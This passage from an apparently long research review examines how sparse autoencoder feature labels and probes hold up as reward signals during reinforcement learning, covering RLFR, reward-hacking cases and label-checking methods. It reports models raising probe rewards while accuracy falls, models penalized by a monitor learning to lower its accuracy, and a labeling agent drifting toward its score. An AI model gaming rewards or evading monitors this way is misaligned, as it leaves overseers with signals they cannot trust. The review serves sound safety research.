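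All three studies measure how much the features' activity changed, but that doesn't show whether the labels still fit. Research on probes, which are simple classifiers, gives more direct evidence because researchers can compare a probe's outputs with known answers. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the starting model scored 0.864 on that model and 0.714 after reinforcement learning on code. A probe refitted to the final model scored 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

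*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on models that learn to bluff, uses a probe to predict whether a problem's answer can be derived. In ten runs that collapsed during training, the original probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score of the underivable problems had risen above zero, the cut-off for calling a problem derivable. A filter with a fixed cut-off would fail after such a shift, though a reward that only compares responses with one another might still work.

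### Reading the text with a frozen copy

Some methods avoid this problem by scoring responses with a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes a response, software runs the text through the copy, and a probe turns the copy's activations into a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design to train a model to write practice tasks. It explains that the reward depends only on the text, so the model can't raise it by shifting its own activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same design to discourage reasoning that is only for show.

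The trained model's representations may still change, which matters if developers later want to read features from that model directly. *EDIT* (2026), a method for training models to grade answers, includes a check for this. The trained model's beliefs about the right mark stayed about twice as close to the frozen copy's as did those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

Training with a frozen reader can still make a model's answers worse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a frozen reader with training through the probe, where gradients pass through the probe into the model. With the frozen reader, the size of a Llama model's activations stayed within 3% of the original, while training through the probe increased it. But after extended training with the frozen reader, the model's answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated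 refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Those scores may well have been correct, since moralizing isn't harmful, but the training no longer had its intended effect.

### RLFR: rewards from fact-checked probes

The strongest evidence that a feature's reading can keep its meaning during training comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers, who work at Goodfire, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

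These "features" are probes, not units of a sparse autoencoder, and the researchers did not use automated labels to choose them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first checked about five million claims in Gemma's long answers. Gemma then tried to fix the unsupported ones, and Gemini graded the attempts. On about 628,000 of these graded attempts, the researchers trained one probe to recognize successful corrections and another to recognize successful retractions. They therefore decided what each probe should detect before training it, whereas autoencoder features are usually learned first and labeled afterward.

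During training, two further probes find doubtful claims. For each claim, the model writes 32 short responses that maintain, retract or correct it. A frozen copy of the original model reads the responses, and the probe's estimate of whether a response succeeded becomes its reward. The copy also judges the responses, and any that are illegible or too vague get a reward of zero or less. Training also includes a KL penalty.

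After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested the model on new prompts, again using Gemini with web search to count false claims. Their main result, a 58% reduction in false claims, combines three effects. The table gives averages over three runs, with the probes choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim.

| What the count covers | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
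|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after subtracting claims it successfully fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 |

Only about 10 of the 58 points come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 points arise because a model makes fewer false claims after it has just read a correction. According to Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, the original model gets about 25 points this way without training.

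The smaller figure is still good evidence about the reward. Gemini counted fewer false claims, so the improvement wasn't confined to the probes' own scores. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't become vague either. But Gemini had also graded the probes' training data, using the same prompts. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the mistake and the test would have missed it. The researchers did check examples by hand.

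They also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. When the probes chose among 32 responses, about 55% of the correctly flagged claims ended up fixed or properly withdrawn, whether the probes used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The detection probes found about 61% of false claims after training and 62% before. So the probes ranked responses about equally well on either model, though their absolute scores could still have shifted, as in *Honesty Is a Race*.

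Training also had a side effect on true claims that the detection probes wrongly flagged, about one per answer. The original model stood by these claims between 29% and 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The probes kept their meaning, but the reward built on them covered only corrections and retractions, so the model had nothing to gain from defending a true claim.

Goodfire says the model learned to write better text instead of changing its activations because of the frozen copy, but calls the result only a first data point. Prasad and colleagues also say that further training might change the result.

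### When the score rises and performance doesn't

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of a simulated robot, reports the opposite result. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Octo-Base, a robot-control model. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot these features were associated with success.

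The researchers then used the features as a reward for choosing actions. Software sampled several short sequences of actions and picked the one with the highest feature reward. This raised the reward far above what random choices earned, but the robot succeeded in only one episode out of four. Its success rate was the same when the software chose sequences at random or used random features. Octo-Base on its own succeeded every time.

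No weights changed, so drifting representations can't explain the failure. Either the software found actions that activated the features without advancing the task, or the features were always too weakly related to success to guide a choice.

Four episodes are very little evidence, since one success in four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The normal model succeeded in all four, so using the features could not have improved on its score. The study shows that a feature reward can rise without any benefit, but not how often this happens.

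A Stanford student project found a similar gap during training. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, with a probe for correct answers as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%, even though the model still wrote in the style of a careful solution.

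The probe itself was good, since using it only to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy by 12 points. The same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 9 points on a model three times the size, but the students used the probe as a reward only on the smaller model. This is a course project with small models and one kind of puzzle, so it is better as a warning than as an estimate of what would happen elsewhere. More generally, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models penalized by a monitor can learn to lower its accuracy, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work.

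### Which differences could explain the results?

| Experiment | Who reads the features or probe | Do gradients pass through the reader? | Length of training | Other checks in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | No | 360 steps | Judge of legibility and detail | Fewer false claims |
| Zhao and colleagues, smallest model | Model in training | No | 250 steps | Program that checks answers | Higher accuracy |
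| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Copy reloaded from the latest version each round | No | 100 steps | None | Accuracy fell by 25 points |
| *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* | Unchanged model | No | No training | None | No better than random choice |

Gradients can't explain the contrast, because none of these experiments passed them through the reader. Using a frozen copy as the reader may explain it better, but the evidence doesn't settle this. Yeung and Ramaswamy also call their reader frozen, but they replaced it each round with the latest version of the model, so it could drift during training. SAEPO's reader changes as well, yet SAEPO works. Prasad and colleagues compared the frozen and trained models as readers only after training, which doesn't show what would have happened if the trained model had supplied the rewards throughout. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*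 comes closest to a direct test, but its two designs differ both in which model reads the text and in whether gradients pass through the reader.

The number of training steps explains little by itself. In the student project, accuracy began to fall after about 30 steps, while RLFR was still improving at 300. The students also used ten times the learning rate, one-twentieth of the KL weight, and a model with one twenty-fourth as many parameters. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

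The other checks in the reward have the best support. Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's score by the true score for the puzzle, so that a wrong answer could never get a high reward. From the same starting model and after the same 100 steps, this design reached about 61% accuracy on the model's first answers, compared with 7% when the probe was the only reward. But that check requires knowing the right answer, and developers often use features because they have no such check. RLFR's judge checked only whether a response was readable, specific and of the right type. It may have helped, but the reported results don't separate its effect from the probe's.

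How the probe or feature was trained probably matters too. RLFR trained its probes on graded attempts at the same task they were later used to reward, while the robot's features came from an autoencoder that had no information about success. Training on the right answers isn't enough, though. The students' probe was also trained on them and had an AUROC of 0.98, but it still failed.

None of the four experiments rewards a sparse autoencoder feature chosen for its automated label, so it remains untested whether such a label would stay true through hundreds of training steps. RLFR's result is only weak evidence on this question because its reward probes were trained on about 628,000 graded attempts, whereas the explainer in the Delphi pipeline writes a label from 40 short passages.

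## How can a label be checked before it is given weight in training?

Before putting a weight on a feature, a developer can gather much more evidence than the explainer had when it wrote the label. The checks range from an hour of reading to a short training run, if the stakes justify one. The table lists the main checks, roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
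|---|---|---|
| Read random activations on the model's own responses | The label is false or too narrow | The feature is silent on text that fits the label |
| Test near misses | The label is too broad, or the feature follows a surface cue | Meanings that nobody thought to test |
| Reword and translate | The feature depends on wording or language | Confusion between a behaviour and its usual subject |
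| Compare features with similar labels | Other features share the label or cover part of the concept | Faults that all the compared features have |
| Amplify the feature | The label omits an effect on the output | Mistakes about which text activates the feature |
| Run a short training trial | The behaviour doesn't change as intended | Slow or rare side effects |

### Reading a random sample

The developer runs the model on the training prompts, picks responses at random from those that activate the feature, and checks whether each one fits the label. If a share $p$ of activations don't fit, the chance of seeing no misfits among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

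$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 60 activations is a misfit, the misfit rate is probably below about 5%. Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes 300 activations without a misfit. One misfit among 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. At 20 seconds per passage, reading 60 takes 20 minutes and reading 300 takes 100 minutes.

This calculation holds only for a random sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that over 98% of activations lie below the top part of the range, and that these weaker activations look much noisier. A random sample of 60 would therefore include about one of the strongest. Even near the top, the passages can quickly stop fitting the pattern. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a post about a new labeling method, describes a feature of Gemma 3 27B whose three strongest passages are about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site. The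 fourth looks like a page from a honey seller, the seventh is a release note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an article about an Indian bandit.

The sample should also weight tokens the way the reward does. If the reward adds up activation strength, the developer can sample tokens in proportion to their activation strength. The share of sampled tokens that don't fit the label then estimates how much of the reward would go to such text. Taking only one token per response keeps a long response from filling the sample.

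Reading the text that activates a feature doesn't show what the feature misses. In the earlier flattery example, 4 of every 85 replies without the feature were flattering, so a random sample of 60 inactive replies would include about three flattering ones. A sample that size would probably miss rarer behaviour. The developer would have to find examples of it another way, such as by text search, and then check whether the feature is active on them.

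In kh4dien and colleagues' experiment, ablating directions that people chose after reading examples worked better than ablating the top-ranked ones. This is the best evidence that reading helps, but it doesn't show how many passages people need to read.

### Near misses

A near miss is a text that closely resembles text that activates a feature but differs in the respect that matters. Standard detection tests rarely include near misses, because they draw inactive passages at random.

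*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find sentences that are better for proving a label wrong, called close negatives. For the Dart feature, a page about JavaScript would be a close negative, because the label "web development instructions" fits the page but the feature should be inactive on it.

The paper also replaces the usual free-form label with a structured description made of separate components, which an explainer refines repeatedly by exploring a tree of revisions. Separate components make it easier to record a second meaning or correct one part of a label without rewriting the rest. Both the format and the tree-based explainer improved the quality of the labels, and the close negatives exposed biases in existing labeling methods. These results do not establish how much a better description would improve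 a training run.

Close negatives matter more in training than in tests on web text, because training prompts often concern one subject. Suppose the Dart feature is active on 5% of a coding assistant's replies, and the label "web development" fits all of those and 40% of the others. Only about 12% of the replies that fit the label would then receive the reward.

Near misses can also show whether a feature responds to a concept or just a word. *SAGE* tested a feature that seemed to respond to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The feature stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door", which supports the reading that it responds to code locks specifically. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent ran a similar test on a feature that seemed to respond to video. It wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature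 responds to recorded evidence.

### A test that no "reasoning" feature passed

In the largest experiment with near misses, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that researchers might label "reasoning". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* compares the features' activations on worked solutions with their activations on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest difference in activation.

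They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, about 44% of features showed a large effect.

For 248 features that had passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that copied the suspected style but contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that starts with "Okay, the biggest issue". This text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached at least half its highest activation on the original solutions. The second was a paraphrase of a real solution, which counted if the feature's activation fell below 5%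 of that highest value. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature to find three of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

An adaptive search like this shows that exceptions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text, so a feature could fail the search and still be a fairly good detector. The search is still a realistic test of a training signal, because training also samples many responses from the model and reinforces the ones that score well. Rewarding the feature can teach the model the style without the reasoning, and penalizing it can teach the model to reword its responses.

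Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. In their simplified setting, the penalty $\lambda$ reduces every feature's value by $\lambda/2$ and sets values below $\lambda/2$ to zero. Suppose a recurring word like "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. With $\lambda=0.4$, the word keeps a value of 0.8 and the other 100 values become zero. The argument assumes a perfect set of directions and leaves out how autoencoders are trained, so it makes the failure plausible but doesn't prove that the penalty causes it. A test of single features also can't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

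### Rewordings and other languages

To test for context dependence, a developer can take 50 responses that activate the feature and fit its label, have a language model paraphrase and translate them, and count how often the feature fails to activate on the new versions. At the rates Karne found in the deepest layer he tested, the feature would miss about 4 of 50 English paraphrases and 17 of 50 Serbian translations in Cyrillic, a gap large enough for this small test to detect. Someone who reads the language should check the translations, because the feature may fail to activate simply because a translation is wrong.

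When a feature fails this test, the usual remedy is to use a different feature or limit the reward to the languages where it works. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a paraphrase keeps the subject as well as the behaviour. A feature that is active on medical questions could pass under the label "careful advice" if all 50 responses were about medicine.

### Comparing features with similar labels

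McCann proposed discrimination scoring for this purpose but hasn't run it. A simpler check is to measure every feature whose label mentions the concept on the same few hundred responses, then read the responses where only some of those features are active. The comparison should also include features that are often active on similar text, whatever their labels, because a narrow feature that has absorbed part of the concept may have a label that doesn't mention it.

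*SAEExplainer* measured how often very different features get similar labels. From 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, it took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and calculated what share of them had labels among the most similar 10%. That share would be 10% if label similarity were unrelated to direction. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's own. A better explainer can therefore make search results easier to tell apart. But the measure compares only directions and wording, so it doesn't show that the more distinctive labels are true.

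### Amplifying the feature

Amplifying a feature and reading what the model writes can reveal an effect on the output that the label leaves out, as it did for Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature. The amplification strength has to be set carefully, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's tool does this by measuring how much amplification changes the model's next-word probabilities. This gave values around 2 to 3, and higher values produced gibberish.

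A change in performance is harder to interpret than a change in subject. When Ma and colleagues amplified each of three "reasoning" features, accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the effects of steering as minimal changes or degradations, but two of these drops are large and leave accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The intervention may simply have disrupted the model's answers.

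The check is of little use in some layers. *SAEExplainer* compares five labeling methods with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, no method scored above 40%, and guessing would score 33%.

### A short trial run

Only training can test whether rewarding or penalizing a feature changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts. A developer can briefly train one copy of the model with the feature in the reward, a second without it, and a third with a random feature that is active about as often. The third copy shows which changes come from adding any extra term to the reward. People, a text search or a separate judge should then compare the copies' responses to new prompts, without relying on the feature's activation.

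The earlier checks show which side effects to measure. In the flattery example, a team that had read the activations would know to count encouraging replies too. With 300 replies from each model, flattery and encouragement would each fall by about three standard errors, so the trial would probably reveal both the harm and the benefit. But that calculation uses the rates at the end of training. A short run changes the model less, so detecting the change takes more replies.

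A short trial run can reveal problems with a label before full training. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's project, accuracy began to fall after about 30 steps while the probe's score kept rising, so a 50-step trial that measured accuracy could have exposed the problem. But a good result after 50 steps is weak evidence about step 500. A short trial is also unlikely to catch a response that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts, which a longer run could find and reinforce.

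### Explainers that test their own labels

Several newer explainers do some of this checking as they generate labels. They give the developer a better initial description, but most of their gains are on measures similar to the ones they optimize.

SAGE uses four instances of GPT-5 to label a feature. The first proposes several explanations based on the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly. The second writes a text to test each explanation, the third compares the feature's activation on that text with the prediction, and the fourth decides whether to accept, reject or revise the explanation. If more than one explanation is accepted, the final label can include several meanings.

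The researchers tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a label that reach at least half the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. SAGE does nearly the same task while writing a label. On held-out passages from the high, middle and low parts of the activation range, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels and only slightly higher, 0.71, for SAGE's. This smaller gain is a better guide to what a developer would notice when reading real responses.

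SAEExplainer trains the model that writes the labels. This model receives a feature's direction as input and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature, and a second model writes four texts for each candidate. The label whose texts activate the feature most becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, and a clearly weaker one becomes the rejected response. SAEExplainer then trains the label-writing model on these pairs with two rounds of DPO.

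On 300 held-out features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer's labels had a generative accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 55.7% for Claude's. The output score, which the training didn't optimize, rose from 69.3% to 76.0%, with a 95% confidence interval on the gain of 0.7 to 12.7 points. SAEExplainer had the best output score in five of the six layers tested, so the improvement extends beyond the reward it was trained on.

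However, when the researchers raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They conclude that selecting for maximum activation narrows the label's meaning. A label that names one reliable trigger can score perfectly on generative accuracy even if it omits everything else that activates the feature. So although these explainers correct labels that are too broad, they may produce more that are too narrow.

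In SAEExplainer, a language model wrote a sentence listing invented film titles, such as "She Hates Paris", for the "Hates" feature. The sentence activated the feature at 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. The paper correctly treats this as confirmation of the label, but the result also shows how easily a model rewarded for activating the feature could get a much higher reward than any natural text would.

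*SAEVerbalizer* also labels a feature from its direction, but it is trained only on Neuronpedia labels that pass a quality filter. Its score is the share of new features for which its label agrees with Neuronpedia's. In its best setting the score was 52% to 81%, depending on how the researchers selected the test features, and in a late layer of the smallest model it was only about 5%. The paper states that agreement doesn't establish correctness, and the score doesn't test whether the label predicts activations. Still, comparing the two labels is an easy way to find features that need a closer look. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while *SAEVerbalizer* labels it "forever", and the feature's strongest activations were on that word.

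The weakest results come from natural-language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic that translates a whole activation into a written description. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* collected these descriptions for the five strongest passages of each of 40 features in Gemma 3 27B, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize each feature's descriptions in a label. The labels' detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. Standard labels written from the same five passages did no better, so the comparison can't show which method is worse. The author attributes the low scores partly to the test's active passages, which were drawn from the sixth to fifteenth strongest and often had little in common with the top five.

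None of these results comes from training a model on features chosen by the new labels.

### What checking costs

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and its labels scored about the same as Delphi's. It is useful to a developer for the tests it can run on a feature already being considered for use in training.

| Features checked | Cost at $0.39 each | Cost at $1.70 each |
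|---|---|---|
| 10 chosen features | $4 | $17 |
| 75 results of a search for "deception" | $29 | $128 |
| All 16,000 in the autoencoder | $6,240 | $27,200 |

At the rates in EleutherAI's 2024 estimate, ordinary labels for 16,000 features would cost about $14 with Llama 3.1 or $91 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It makes sense to label every feature cheaply and check only those being considered for use in training. Checking ten features costs little compared with a training run, so expense is a poor reason to skip it.

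Checking every search result is better than checking only the ten most promising, because 65 of the 75 results in the earlier example were wrong. But checking search results won't uncover a deception feature that the search missed because its label sounds harmless. Finding such features requires checking every feature in the autoencoder, or comparing features on examples of deception without using their labels.

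The agent also needs supervision. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. Early findings also got lost in long investigations. Using a fixed list of tests and showing a person the raw results would make it harder for the agent to optimize for its score.

### Training a probe instead

A developer who already knows which concept to reward may not need a labeled feature. People can write a definition, collect examples that do and don't meet it, and train a probe on the model's activations. A simple probe computes

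$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The definition comes first, so no explainer has to guess what the probe means. Held-out examples give its error rates directly, and the developer can add near misses, paraphrases and translations to the training data instead of just discovering that they fail. Goodfire's RLFR used probes in this way.

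Probes can still learn the wrong property. If all the honest examples are also short, the probe may learn to detect length instead of honesty, as Bhalla and colleagues' probe for bold type detected heavy formatting in general. Even an accurate probe can fail as a reward, as Yeung and Ramaswamy's did. A probe therefore needs the same near-miss tests and trial run as a feature does.

A probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to train it on. SAEVerbalizer points out that earlier methods that start from a concept depend on people's guesses about which concepts to look for and how to define them. Movva and colleagues found unprompted remarks about environmental sustainability by looking at features in preference data, and few developers would have thought to train a probe for those.

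The two methods can work together. A feature's label can suggest a concept that nobody had considered, and people can then define it, collect examples and train a probe to supply the reward. If the label is wrong, the developer has wasted some time collecting examples, but the feature's unlabeled meanings never enter the reward.
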